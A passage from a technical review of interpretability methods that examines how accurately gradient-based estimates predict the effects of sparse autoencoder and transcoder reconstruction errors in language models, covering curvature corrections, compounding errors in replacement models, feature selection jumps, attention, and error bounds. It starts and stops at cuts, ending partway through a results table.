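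Corrections helped much less on facts. Integrated gradients would give the exact effect with enough points, but with ten points they still left an error of 40.57% on Gemma-2-2B. Either these responses curve too sharply for ten points to capture, or part of that error has another cause.

One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names had a true effect of 0.765, which ranked seventh of 144 heads. Its gradient estimate was 0.174, which ranked 27th. One Hessian step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so an analyst who used the score would have known to check the estimate.

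Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the components that the score flags. On GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. However, the score contains δᵀHδ, so computing the score already gives the one-step correction. The score is more useful for deciding which errors to correct with several steps or an exact rerun.

### From single features to whole error vectors

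Zhang and Wang got their best results with SAE features. They used SAEs for the residual stream at layers 5 and 9 of GPT-2 and measured the exact effects of about 2,500 features per layer on the names task. The correlation between the linear estimates and the exact effects was 0.9999 at layer 5 and 0.9996 at layer 9. Adding the Hessian term reduced the small remaining errors by more than 80%.

The estimate −λ·ε can be less accurate than a linear estimate for a single feature. A single feature usually makes up a small part of an activation, so changing it moves the activation a short distance, where a straight line is a good approximation. An error vector contains everything the SAE missed and can be many times longer than one feature's contribution.

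The error ε can also combine many small pieces that interact. If ε is the sum of 100 missed features, δᵀHδ contains 100 terms for individual features and one term for each of the 4,950 pairs. Tests on single features measure only the individual terms. The pair terms may partly cancel, but this isn't guaranteed.

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) shows that interactions between features can be substantial. When features changed together, adding up their separate effects left a residual of 0.64 on a set of exam questions, and including pairwise effects lowered it to 0.39. Across six SAEs for Gemma-3 1B, reconstruction error, measured as the fraction of variance unexplained, had almost no correlation with mistakes about the sign of a joint effect. These experiments combined features that the SAEs had found, so they are indirect evidence about what SAEs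 miss.

Zhang and Wang's results are much less encouraging for larger changes than for single features. They replaced one token in each prompt with a random one, then swapped in the resulting activations one component at a time. The table gives the median relative error of the estimated effects.

| Activation changed | Model | One gradient | One Hessian step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
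| Attention head | GPT-2 | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Whole residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |
| Whole residual stream | GPT-2 | 42.1% | 14.2% |
| Whole MLP output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% |

An SAE error is probably between a single feature and a whole residual stream in size. If it were a quarter as long as one of these swaps and J curved equally in its direction, a 45% relative error in the linear estimate would shrink to about 11%. This is a rough guess, because J may curve more or less in the direction of an SAE error than in the direction of a swap.

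The direct checks described earlier (Marks and colleagues on Pythia-70M, Kutsyk and colleagues on Gemma-2 2B) are better evidence because they used actual SAE errors, but they covered only swaps, not deletion.

Gradient-based estimates were also weak predictors of errors in a larger model, Qwen3-32B. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied rewritten versions of exam questions that the model had answered correctly. They measured how each rewrite changed the final token's activation halfway through the network, and used gradients to predict from that change whether the answer would become wrong. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.683, well below the 0.869 from using the model's margin between the right answer and its nearest rival on the original question. The model got 193 of the 2,394 rewrites wrong, but the estimated changes were almost never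 large enough to flip an answer.

A rewrite also changes the activations at other tokens, which the estimate ignored, so this test did not isolate the effect of curvature. In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues changed only selected activations and kept the rest of the prompt fixed. Averaging gradients along the path then gave a better estimate of the effect than a single gradient did, so curvature contributed to the error.

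### What happens as an error grows

Researchers can also study curvature by scaling up an error and measuring how the output changes. This work began with Gurnee's 2024 finding that SAE errors damage the output more than random perturbations of the same length. His random perturbations were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) argued in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that this made the comparison unfair.

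They proposed two better baselines. One was the difference between two real activations from other text, and the other was the difference between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Perturbations of both kinds were generally about as harmful as SAE errors of the same length. The match was close at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, but a difference remained at some layers.

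A matched baseline also makes sense because SAE errors have structure. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector.

Lee and Heimersheim then extended the errors at layer 6 to lengths of up to 101. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. As the errors grew, the KL divergence from the original output stayed low at first, then rose more steeply and roughly linearly. For ordinary SAEs, errors of a given length did more damage when the SAE used fewer features per token.

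End-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output probabilities as well as or instead of its activations, behaved differently. Lengthening their errors had little effect on the divergence up to a length of about 50, after which it rose sharply. Training had evidently produced errors in directions where the model tolerates fairly large changes. A gradient taken on the flat part of such a curve would not predict the rise.

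The flat start is partly an effect of the measure. The KL divergence has zero gradient at the original activation, so it starts flat even if every logit changes linearly. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, avoided this by measuring the distance between the original and perturbed activations after the last layer. They still found a plateau when they moved an activation at layer 1 towards one from another prompt. This final-layer distance grew slowly and then jumped. It grew fastest, on average, after a move of about 20, roughly half the typical distance between the two layer 1 activations.

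Both studies used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, but later work suggests that plateaus are common. *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports plateaus (stable regions) in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and their edges appeared sharper in models trained with more compute. If so, linear estimates that cross an edge could become less accurate as training compute grows.

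Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found plateaus in six models with up to 9 billion parameters. They rotated an early activation towards a chosen direction and recorded the angle at which a late layer's response crossed a threshold. Directions for single concepts, such as gender or wealth, reached the threshold sooner than mixtures of two concepts did. They modeled the response as depending on

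w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ

where v₁ and v₂ are the parts of the perturbation along the two directions and w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them. With p = 2 this is a quadratic form, like δᵀHδ, and mixtures have no advantage. The measured p was about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. SAE feature directions were in between.

At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive feature directions has to be only about 5% longer than a single one to have the same effect. If the same formula held for 100 directions, an even mixture would have to be about 35% longer. A reconstruction error made up of many faint features could then do less damage than an equally long error that is mostly one missing feature. This is a prediction, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not test reconstruction errors.

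Researchers do not yet know what produces the plateaus. Saturated attention is an obvious candidate. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) showed that softmax can produce a plateau in a constructed example, but they did not find attention responsible for the plateaus in real models. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, propose that the layers funnel perturbed activations back towards regions that produce coherent text. They found separate basins along the directions of particular features, and pushing an activation far enough moved it from one basin to another.

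The matrix that produces the logits is linear, so it has no curvature, but it still amplifies some directions more than others. According to *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), the squared change in the logits is Σσⱼ²eⱼ², where eⱼ is the size of the error along direction j and σⱼ is the matrix's gain in that direction. The gradient already accounts for these differences in gain, but not for changes in sensitivity along the way from x to x̂.

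The linear estimate may well be accurate if that path stays on a plateau. If the path crosses the edge, the estimate is likely to be too small, and a Hessian term computed at x may not help because the curvature there gives little sign of the edge. A multi-step correction can detect the edge only if some of its steps land beyond it.

### Learning corrections from a few exact measurements

Zhang and colleagues avoid second derivatives by measuring some effects exactly and using the errors in those estimates to adjust the others. On a single prompt, many of the errors have the same sign, so one shift can improve most of the estimates.

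Their method measures a small sample that includes components with both large and small estimates. It adds the sample's median mistake (measured minus estimated effect) to every unmeasured estimate, then uses the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates.

They tested this on neurons in Gemma-2-9B, making 256 exact measurements in each layer of 14,336 neurons. The average error was 17–26% lower than when they spent the same running time only on checking the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When they calculated the shift from the largest estimates instead, the average error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on the names task.

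The linear estimate's mistakes also recur across prompts. In two Qwen models, the researchers measured some attention heads' effects exactly on one set of factual prompts, then used the estimate's average mistake for each head to correct that head's estimated average effect on another set. They measured only 13–18% of the heads and left the other averages uncorrected, but the error over all heads still fell by 75–79%. Their projections suggest that, where the correction helps, it takes 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the measurements used.

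Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method on sparse features, and it would need some changes to handle reconstruction errors. A 50-token prompt has only 50 residual stream errors per layer, so an analyst could often measure all of them. Sampling errors from every layer would require fewer measurements, but a single shift for the whole network may not work, because Marks and colleagues found underestimates mainly in the early layers.

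Corrections learned across prompts look more promising for tasks with a fixed template, where the same layer and token position recur. But on the names task, they raised the error of the averages for Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. Zhang and colleagues had measured heads mainly on prompts with large estimates, and the errors on those prompts were probably not typical of the rest.

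## When the error changes along with the activations

The estimate −λ·ε treats the reconstruction error as a fixed vector. This is correct when a researcher deletes one error and keeps the rest of the original network. But when every stand-in runs at once, the errors change along with their inputs, and an estimate based on the original network's gradient can be wrong even when every error is tiny.

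### How an error passes through a replacement model

As before, let fₗ be the function that layer l computes in the original network. Let gₗ be the same layer with a stand-in inside it, and let δₗ be the replacement model's activation minus the original's. One layer later the difference is

δₗ₊₁ = gₗ(hₗ + δₗ) − fₗ(hₗ)

Adding and subtracting gₗ(hₗ) splits this into two parts:

δₗ₊₁ = [gₗ(hₗ + δₗ) − gₗ(hₗ)] + [gₗ(hₗ) − fₗ(hₗ)]

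The second bracket is rₗ = −ε, the change that the stand-in causes when its input is the original activation. The first bracket is the replaced layer's response to the difference it inherits. To first order this response is Gₗδₗ, where Gₗ is the Jacobian of gₗ, so

δₗ₊₁ ≈ Gₗδₗ + rₗ

This formula has Gₗ where the derivation of −λ·ε used Fₗ, the Jacobian of the original layer. The resulting difference, (Gₗ − Fₗ)δₗ, is how much rₗ changes when the layer's input changes. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the first term becomes a sum, because the predicted output at one layer depends on features from all earlier layers.

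For example, suppose the activation after the first layer is h₁ = 1 and its reconstruction is 1.1. The next layer computes h², its stand-in outputs h, and the result is the final output J. When the input is 1, both output 1, so the second stand-in has no error there. The original model's gradient there is 2, which predicts that J will change by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. But the fully replaced model outputs 1.1, so J changes by only 0.1.

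| Error in h₁ | Estimate from the original gradient | True change, first stand-in only | True change, both stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0201 | 0.01 |

As the error shrinks, the estimate for the first stand-in alone becomes almost exact, but the estimate for both stays twice as large as it should be, so the mistake is first-order. Correcting for curvature would raise the estimate to 0.21 and make it slightly worse.

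One remedy is to backpropagate through the stand-ins instead of the original layers, using Gₗ in the recursion for the adjoint. In the example, this gives a gradient of 1 and the correct answer, 0.1. In code, the remedy means adding the errors back as constants and leaving out the pass-through gradient that Marks and colleagues use. Analysts should omit that gradient when estimating the effect of full replacement but keep it when estimating the effect of deleting one error. The signed paths in an attribution graph also run through the stand-ins, so apart from their frozen attention and normalization, they are closer to an estimate for full replacement than to one for a single deletion.

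Another remedy keeps the original gradient but measures each error on the altered activations. When the input is 1.1, the second layer should output 1.21 but its stand-in outputs 1.1, an error of −0.11. The estimate becomes 0.2 − 0.11 = 0.09, and curvature accounts for the remaining 0.01. This requires running the replacement model, which already gives the new J, but the estimate also shows how much each layer contributes to the change. The dual-weighted residual method likewise computes the residual at the approximate solution.

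Small differences in slope can compound over many layers. Suppose each of 36 stand-ins adds 0.01 to the same coordinate, and the original layers pass changes along at full size. The original gradient predicts a total change of 0.36. If each replaced layer instead magnifies the change it receives by 5%, the total is 0.96, and if each shrinks it by 5%, the total is 0.17.

### Matching outputs without matching slopes

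Training a transcoder to reduce squared error makes its outputs similar to the MLP's on the training text, but doesn't directly make their slopes similar. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example in which the outputs are similar but the slopes differ. The transcoder is trained to imitate a layer that computes the absolute value of each input coordinate, which takes two simple neurons per coordinate. Most of the training inputs were random, but 5% were the same vector p, with ones in its first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere.

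The transcoder learned a feature that activates on p and outputs p, although nothing in the original layer does this. This shortcut lets the transcoder represent p with one active feature instead of three, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

Suppose this feature's activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and no other feature is active on p. The transcoder then outputs (1, 1, 1) in the first three coordinates, so its error is zero. If an earlier stand-in lowers x₁ to 0.7, the original layer outputs (0.7, 1, 1), but the transcoder outputs (0.7, 0.7, 0.7). Changing one coordinate has created errors in the other two, and no weighting of the original error could have predicted them because that error was zero.

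Olah describes the work as very preliminary, but there is evidence of mismatched slopes in real models. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of a transcoder and the MLP it imitates at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Treating each matrix as one long vector, they found a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 would mean the two are proportional. Nearly all the similarity came from transcoder features that closely resembled individual MLP neurons, and the other features reached only about 0.05 on their own. In late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons, with no training, matched the true Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder.

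The figure of 0.3 overstates the problem for errors in the residual stream. Skip connections carry most of a change past the MLP, and this part is identical in both networks. The comparison also covers every input direction, including many that reconstruction errors may rarely take. Olah adds that a perfect match may not be desirable. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian will contain one large response that matters and nine small ones that a good transcoder could ignore. Even so, a similarity of 0.3 is too low to assume that Gₗ and Fₗ are interchangeable.

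Olah proposes fixing this by penalizing the difference between the two Jacobians during training. Computing both matrices in full would take too much compute, so the penalty multiplies each by a random vector and compares the results. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorized feature, though some other features were still slightly off. A transcoder could also lower the penalty without fixing the problem, by using features that have steep slopes but are barely active.

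CLTs can also depart from the original computation by skipping intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model of Boolean logic in which CLTs replaced multi-step circuits with sums of one-step circuits that gave the same outputs. If A activates B and B activates C in the original network, a CLT can instead have A write directly to both B and C. An error that suppresses B would then stop C in the original network but not in the replacement.

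Language models show hints of this too. In two open CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They consider this preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections do not follow the original model's computation.

### Running every stand-in at once

Full replacement tests all of these effects together. Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model kept its top prediction on only about 50% of prompts when the best CLT replaced its MLPs. Attention and normalization ran normally, so they could respond to the accumulated errors.

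The test was harder than one on ordinary text because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, and a small change in the logits can easily flip such predictions. But a replacement model can match the top token without matching the rest of the distribution. Agreement rose with CLT size and was higher for CLTs than for per-layer transcoders.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports much higher agreement, 98.7%, for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on prompts about the memory of AI agents. Because the models and prompts are so different, comparing this result with the 50% figure gives little evidence about which transcoders are better. Agreement is also easy on prompts where the original model is confident, and it is automatic if researchers add the errors back as constants.

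Errors can compound even more in image generators. FLUX.1 produces an image in four denoising steps, and each step runs the whole network on the previous step's output. Mazur and colleagues point out that a small error in each transcoder can build up over 16 layers and four steps into a visibly different image. They tested the generator on 512 prompts with all 32 MLPs replaced and no error terms, because the reconstruction error at each layer is not enough to predict the size of the final drift.

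### Comparing responses to a perturbation

Full replacement mixes the errors with the network's response to them. To study the response alone, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way. They froze the original model's attention patterns to match the local replacement model. The perturbations were in random directions, along the direction that a feature reads, or made by changing a feature in an earlier layer.

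One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalized squared error of exactly 0.4. The difference between the two changes was about 63% as long as the true change, which is large for a single layer.

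The discrepancy grew over later layers. The direction of the change gradually became less accurate, but its size could become very wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalization causes this, because the original model rescales a perturbed activation while the local replacement model keeps using the old scale. If so, better transcoders would not fix that part of the problem.

Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations more accurately, but their responses to perturbations were slightly worse in direction and worse still in size. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that reducing reconstruction error does not necessarily bring the two models' slopes closer together. Per-layer transcoders had a lower squared error than CLTs after one layer, but the discrepancy then grew slightly faster in the largest per-layer transcoders.

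The rank correlation of 0.72 mentioned earlier, between graph influence and the effects of deleting features, looks more reassuring, but it does not test whether the effects have the right size. The intervention also held the MLP outputs at precomputed values for a few layers and kept attention fixed, so a feature's direct effects on later features were nearly certain to agree with the graph. The experiment therefore mainly tested indirect effects.

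Neither experiment used reconstruction errors as the perturbation, but they suggest that a replacement model's estimate of how an error spreads is more reliable over one or two layers than over ten.

### Features that switch on and off

A Jacobian describes how a stand-in responds to small, smooth changes, but the outputs of many stand-ins can also jump. A TopK SAE gives every feature a score, keeps the k highest, and sets the rest to zero. If a change in the activation lifts a feature's score just past the cutoff, that feature's coefficient jumps from zero to roughly the cutoff value.

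Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens. The study used five public pairs of TopK SAEs on adjacent layers of small Pythia models, most with 16 active features out of 32,768. Setting one active feature to zero changed which features the next SAE selected in 74–89% of cases. Reducing a feature by a tenth changed the selection in 19–25% of cases, because an unselected feature is usually just below the cutoff. When the selection did change, the features that entered or left accounted for most of the squared change in the coefficients.

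These experiments changed only single features. Deleting an SAE's whole error vector would probably move the activation farther than zeroing one feature, so it should change the next selection at least as often.

A standard attribution graph assigns the predicted changes only to features that were already active. Li proposes a "margin graph", which adds the predicted change to every feature's score and then selects the top k again. For the TopK SAEs at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, this cut the median error in the predicted coefficient changes from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. The standard graph did much better on a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose coefficients rise smoothly from zero, with an error of 0.075. The JumpReLU features that Ameisen and colleagues use also jump at a threshold, so they are probably closer to the TopK case.

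More accurate predictions of the features led to less accurate predictions of the output. Li wrote each set of coefficients back into Pythia-70M, kept the old reconstruction error, and ran the rest of the model. J was the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The table gives the average error in the predicted change in J, in logits.

| Coefficients written into the model | Average error |
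|---|---|
| Standard graph, original selection | 0.146 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact new coefficients | 0.269 |
| Margin graph, new selection | 0.285 |

Even with the exact coefficients, the results were worse than predicting no change, so bad coefficient predictions cannot be the main cause. The cause is the old error vector, which no longer matches the new features.

For example, suppose an SAE has one feature for each of two coordinates and keeps only the larger coordinate. For x = (1, 0.99), it selects the first feature, so x̂ = (1, 0) and ε = (0, 0.99). If an earlier change lowers the first coordinate to 0.98, the SAE selects the second feature instead, so x̂ = (0, 0.99) and ε = (0.98, 0). The activation has moved by only 0.02, but x̂ and ε have each moved by about 1.4 in nearly opposite directions.

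Combining the new x̂ with the old ε gives (0, 1.98), far from the true activation of (0.98, 0.99). Keeping both the old selection and the old ε gives exactly the right answer. The standard graph benefits from the same coincidence because it misses both the jump in the features and the opposite jump in the error, and the two omissions largely cancel.

Li's measurements on the TopK pairs show this cancellation. The features that entered or left typically produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the whole change in the activation, and the change in ε offset the excess. The output test covered only one task and one pair of SAEs, so the error sizes may not carry over to other models. But because x = x̂ + ε, an opposite jump in ε must cancel any jump in x̂ that does not appear in x.

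The margin graph also loses its advantage when an analyst removes many features at once. With all 16 active features of the earlier Pythia-70M SAE set to zero, its median coefficient error was 0.670, versus 0.631 for the standard graph. Averaging the gradient at five points before selecting again reduced the error to 0.124. Someone who needs only the new coefficients may be better off recomputing them, which took 2.9 milliseconds for 48 interventions on a data-center GPU, versus 10.3 milliseconds for the margin graph.

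### Passing a change through two layers

The problem gets worse when a prediction passes through an SAE and continues to another layer. Li zeroed or shrank features at layer 3 of Pythia-70M and predicted the coefficients at layer 5 in several ways. Some predictions converted the change at layer 4 into features, decoded those features back into an activation, and passed only that on. Others passed on the whole change in the activation and used an SAE only at layer 5.

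| What passes through layer 4 | Median error at layer 5 |
|---|---|
| Decoded features, standard graph | 0.884 |
| Decoded features, margin graph | 0.999 |
| Decoded features, exact coefficients | 0.996 |
| Whole activation change, estimated with Jacobians | 0.053 |
| Whole activation change, exact | 0.029 |

Predicting no change gives an error of 1. Even with exact coefficients in the middle, the decoded features were useless for predicting the next layer, because decoding discards the change in ε at layer 4. Li recommends keeping predictions in the residual stream until the last layer.

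Backpropagation through the original network does this. When a single error is deleted, λ includes the effects of changes that later SAEs would fail to reconstruct, so −λ·ε avoids the problem. A graph that connects SAE features layer by layer and treats the errors in between as constants is more vulnerable to it. Transcoder graphs should be less affected than SAE graphs, because a transcoder replaces only the MLP's output and the residual stream carries the rest of the change past it, but Li did not test transcoders.

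### Errors that change where the model attends

An error can also affect the output by changing the attention pattern. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, which would contribute +1 and −1 to J if given full attention. Their attention scores are 2 and 0, so their attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and J is 0.76. If the first token's score comes entirely from a reconstruction error that has no effect on what the head copies, deleting the error makes the scores equal, and J falls to 0.

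| Method | Predicted change in J |
|---|---|
| Attribution graph with frozen attention | 0 |
| Full gradient, −λ·ε | −0.42 |
| Exact deletion | −0.76 |

The full gradient includes the change in attention to first order but leaves out the higher-order effects of the softmax's curvature. The attribution graph leaves out the change in attention entirely, so an error that affects the output only through attention has no edge to the output, however large its effect. The perturbation tests could not have detected this omission, because Ameisen and colleagues froze attention in both models.

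Attention is often the most interesting part of the computation. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". Its attribution graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Similarly, graphs for multiple-choice questions trace the answer "B" to the letter B in the question without showing how the model picked the right option. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many such cases the graphs are essentially useless.

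Some of the same researchers later developed a partial repair. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that a head computes before the softmax. In a standard attention layer, leaving aside normalization and constant terms, this score is

s = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q is the activation at the token doing the looking, x_k is the activation at the token it might attend to, and W is a matrix of the head's weights. Writing each activation as x̂ + ε gives four terms:

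s = x̂_qᵀWx̂_k + ε_qᵀWx̂_k + x̂_qᵀWε_k + ε_qᵀWε_k

The first term splits into contributions from pairs of features, which an analyst can inspect. The other three terms contain errors. Deleting ε_q alone changes the score by exactly −ε_qᵀWx_k, with no linear approximation. Deleting both errors removes the last three terms, and their effects do not simply add up because one of those terms contains both errors. In models that encode position by rotating vectors, W also depends on the distance between the tokens.

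This explains a head's scores, but an analyst also needs to know which heads matter for each edge. With 32 heads per layer, a path across three layers has 33³ = 35,937 possible routes, counting the option of skipping attention at each layer. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and computing edges only between neighboring layers. Each route within an edge then passes through at most one attention head, so they can calculate how much each head contributes.

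They considered using sparse replacements for attention, or SAEs on the attention outputs, but found that errors accumulated in the residual stream and error nodes dominated the results. The drawback of their choice is that the edges pass through the original MLPs, so each edge is a gradient estimate, subject to error from curvature, rather than an exact linear contribution as in a transcoder graph.

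The method did explain the "Sally" prediction. The relevant heads matched names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match made the model predict generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the other heads' attention. This suggests that other heads normally compensate. Deleting an error that redirects one head could trigger the same kind of compensation, which a gradient taken before the deletion may not capture well.

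The repair explains attention scores, but the share of attention each token receives also depends on competition between tokens, and the method doesn't automatically identify which competing scores mattered. Even with the repair, errors can hide the cause of an attention pattern. On a question about the year World War II ended, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attended to the option carrying "correct answer" features, but they could not fully trace how the model had computed those features because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

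Another option is to recompute the attention pattern exactly for each intervention and use a linear estimate for the rest of the layer, as Li did. After Li selected features again, the median coefficient error for the Pythia-70M pair fell from 0.121 to 0.072. Softmax evidently caused much of the remaining error in that small model, although the test changed features at a single token and kept the earlier tokens fixed.

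Replacing attention with a sparse approximation would include it in the replacement model but add new errors. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) does this for a chess model, using transcoders for the MLPs and sparse modules called Lorsas for attention. In every module, the typical error was less than 30% of the length of the true output, and the module explained more than 60% of the variance. The attention modules did worst in the middle layers, where errors can grow through the many layers that follow.

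## Testing the estimate and turning it into a bound

Curvature and shifting errors can both make the estimate −λ·ε wrong, and its value doesn't show whether they have. A researcher can measure how accurate the estimate usually is by rerunning the model for a sample of errors. Guaranteeing its accuracy is much harder. The methods that offer guarantees apply to linear equations or very small networks, or guarantee something other than the output.

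### The effectivity index

Numerical analysts judge an error estimate by its effectivity index, the estimated error divided by the true error. Roth and colleagues take the absolute value of both and want the index to approach 1 as the mesh becomes finer. If they do not know the exact answer, they use a solution on a very fine grid instead. For a reconstruction error at one site, the original network supplies the exact answer:

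I = −λ·ε / [J(x̂) − J(x)]

Keeping the signs is better here because absolute values would give a perfect score to an estimate of 0.5 when the true change is −0.5. With the signs kept, the index is −1.

Researchers can shrink the error artificially by deleting only a fraction of it, since they have no mesh to refine. In the earlier example with J = 0.1x₁ + x₂², the index is 0.87 for the whole error, 0.93 for half of it and 0.96 for a quarter. If the index approaches 1 as the fraction shrinks, the gradient is correct and the estimate's remaining inaccuracy comes from curvature. If the index approaches another value, the code probably has a bug. In the earlier SAE example, leaving out the pass-through gradient gave earlier layers a gradient of 5.4 instead of 6, so their index would approach 0.9.

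### What to measure and report

The sample should include small estimates as well as large ones, because an error with a small estimate can have a large effect. Zhang and colleagues sort a layer's neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups and draw the same number from each. Samples of 32 or 64 were better than 16 for learning the typical mistake, and samples of 128 did not consistently improve on them. Rare mistakes need a larger sample. In one GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

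The table shows five invented sites. A, C and E reuse numbers from earlier examples.

| Site | Estimate | Exact effect | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| B | −0.30 | −0.40 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.02 | −0.01 | −2.00 |
| E | −0.015 | −0.498 | 0.03 |

The estimate has the right sign at four of the five sites. The rank correlation between the sizes of the estimated and exact effects is only 0.4, mostly because E has the smallest estimate and the second-largest effect. The median index, 0.33, is more informative than the average, which D pulls down to almost exactly zero even though D hardly matters. Another option is to divide the sum of the absolute mistakes by the sum of the absolute effects, as Zhang and colleagues do, which gives 46% here. A report should also list the worst cases individually, since E alone accounts for 60% of the total mistake.

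These measures can disagree on real data too. Zhang and Wang found that the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between attention heads' estimated and exact effects ranged from 0.35 on Pythia-410M to 0.72 on Gemma-2-2B. Yet on the GPT-2 names task, the estimates identified 19 of the 20 most important heads.

Even the exact effects contain rounding error. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the final readout at higher numerical precision, the benefit of their correction on Gemma-2-9B fell from 17–26% to 10–23%. An index for an effect close to the rounding error is meaningless, so it makes sense to set a minimum effect size before calculating ratios.

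### Why the obvious bounds fail

An estimate predicts the effect of an error. An empirical bound is a limit that held in all or nearly all tested cases. A guaranteed bound is a limit proven to hold for every case within a stated range.

The sum of the estimates' absolute values, Σ|λ·ε|, bounds the errors' combined effect on J in a linear network, because it allows for every error pushing J in the same direction. In a nonlinear network, it can fail as a bound even for a single error. At site E, for example, it is 0.015, while the effect is 0.498.

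Replacing the estimates with exact single-site effects does not help either. Let J = xy with x = y = 0, and suppose deleting one error raises x to 1 and deleting another raises y to 1. Deleting either error alone leaves J at 0, but deleting both raises it to 1.

Lipschitz constants give a valid bound on the effect of deleting ε. A layer has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the length of the change in its input. The bound is the length of ε multiplied by the constants of all later layers and of J. Attention multiplies activations together, so its sensitivity grows with their size, and its constant holds only over a limited range of activations.

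The product of the layers' constants can be far too large because it counts every layer as amplifying the change as much as it can. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, but together they return their input unchanged. A stack of 36 such alternating layers has a true constant of 1, while the product is 2³⁶, or about 69 billion.

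Bounds on curvature have a similar problem. Because the relevant factors can multiply with depth, Zhang and Wang bound curvature only for one component on one prompt, along the straight path from the old activation to the new one, and not for a whole transformer.

### Bounds based on curvature

Zhang and Wang assume that the Hessian H changes at a limited rate along this path. If its change is never more than a constant L₃ times the distance moved, then the true effect of a change δ satisfies

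|true effect − (λ·δ + ½δᵀHδ)| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6

where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. This limits what remains after the Hessian correction. Their first proposition turns it into a statement about the uncorrected estimate. Let R be the reliability score (the size of the second-order term relative to the estimate), and let α be the limit above divided by |½δᵀHδ|. If α is less than 1, then

(1 − α)R ≤ |true effect − λ·δ| / |λ·δ| ≤ (1 + α)R

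The relative error is therefore close to R when α is small.

In the earlier example with J = 0.1x₁ + x₂³, the linear estimate was 0.88 and the true change was 1.177. The second-order term is 0.27, so R is 0.31. The third derivative of x₂³ is 6, so L₃ = 6 is large enough, and the remainder is at most 0.047. This makes α about 0.17, and the proposition puts the relative error between 25% and 36%, which contains the actual value of 34%. The true change is also within 0.047 of the corrected estimate, 1.15, as the bound requires.

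The second proposition covers a set of sites when the analyst corrects only those with a reliability score of at least τ. It limits the mistake in the total:

|sum of true effects − sum of estimates| ≤ τ Σ|λᵢ·δᵢ| + Σ L₃,ᵢ‖δᵢ‖³/6

The first sum on the right covers only the uncorrected sites, and the second covers all of them. If τ is 0.1 and the uncorrected estimates have a total size of 4 logits, they add at most 0.4 logits to the limit. But the "sum of true effects" adds up the effects of separate deletions, so it leaves out interactions between the errors. In the example with J = xy, this sum is 0, while the joint effect is 1.

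Both propositions require a value for L₃, which nobody knows for a real network. Zhang and Wang estimated it for attention heads by computing Hδ at the start, middle and end of each path and measuring how fast it changed between those points. They then checked whether the resulting bound was at least as large as the error left after the Hessian correction.

| Model | Head–prompt pairs | Limit held | Median ratio of limit to actual mistake |
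|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2,877 | 82.4% | 3.4 |
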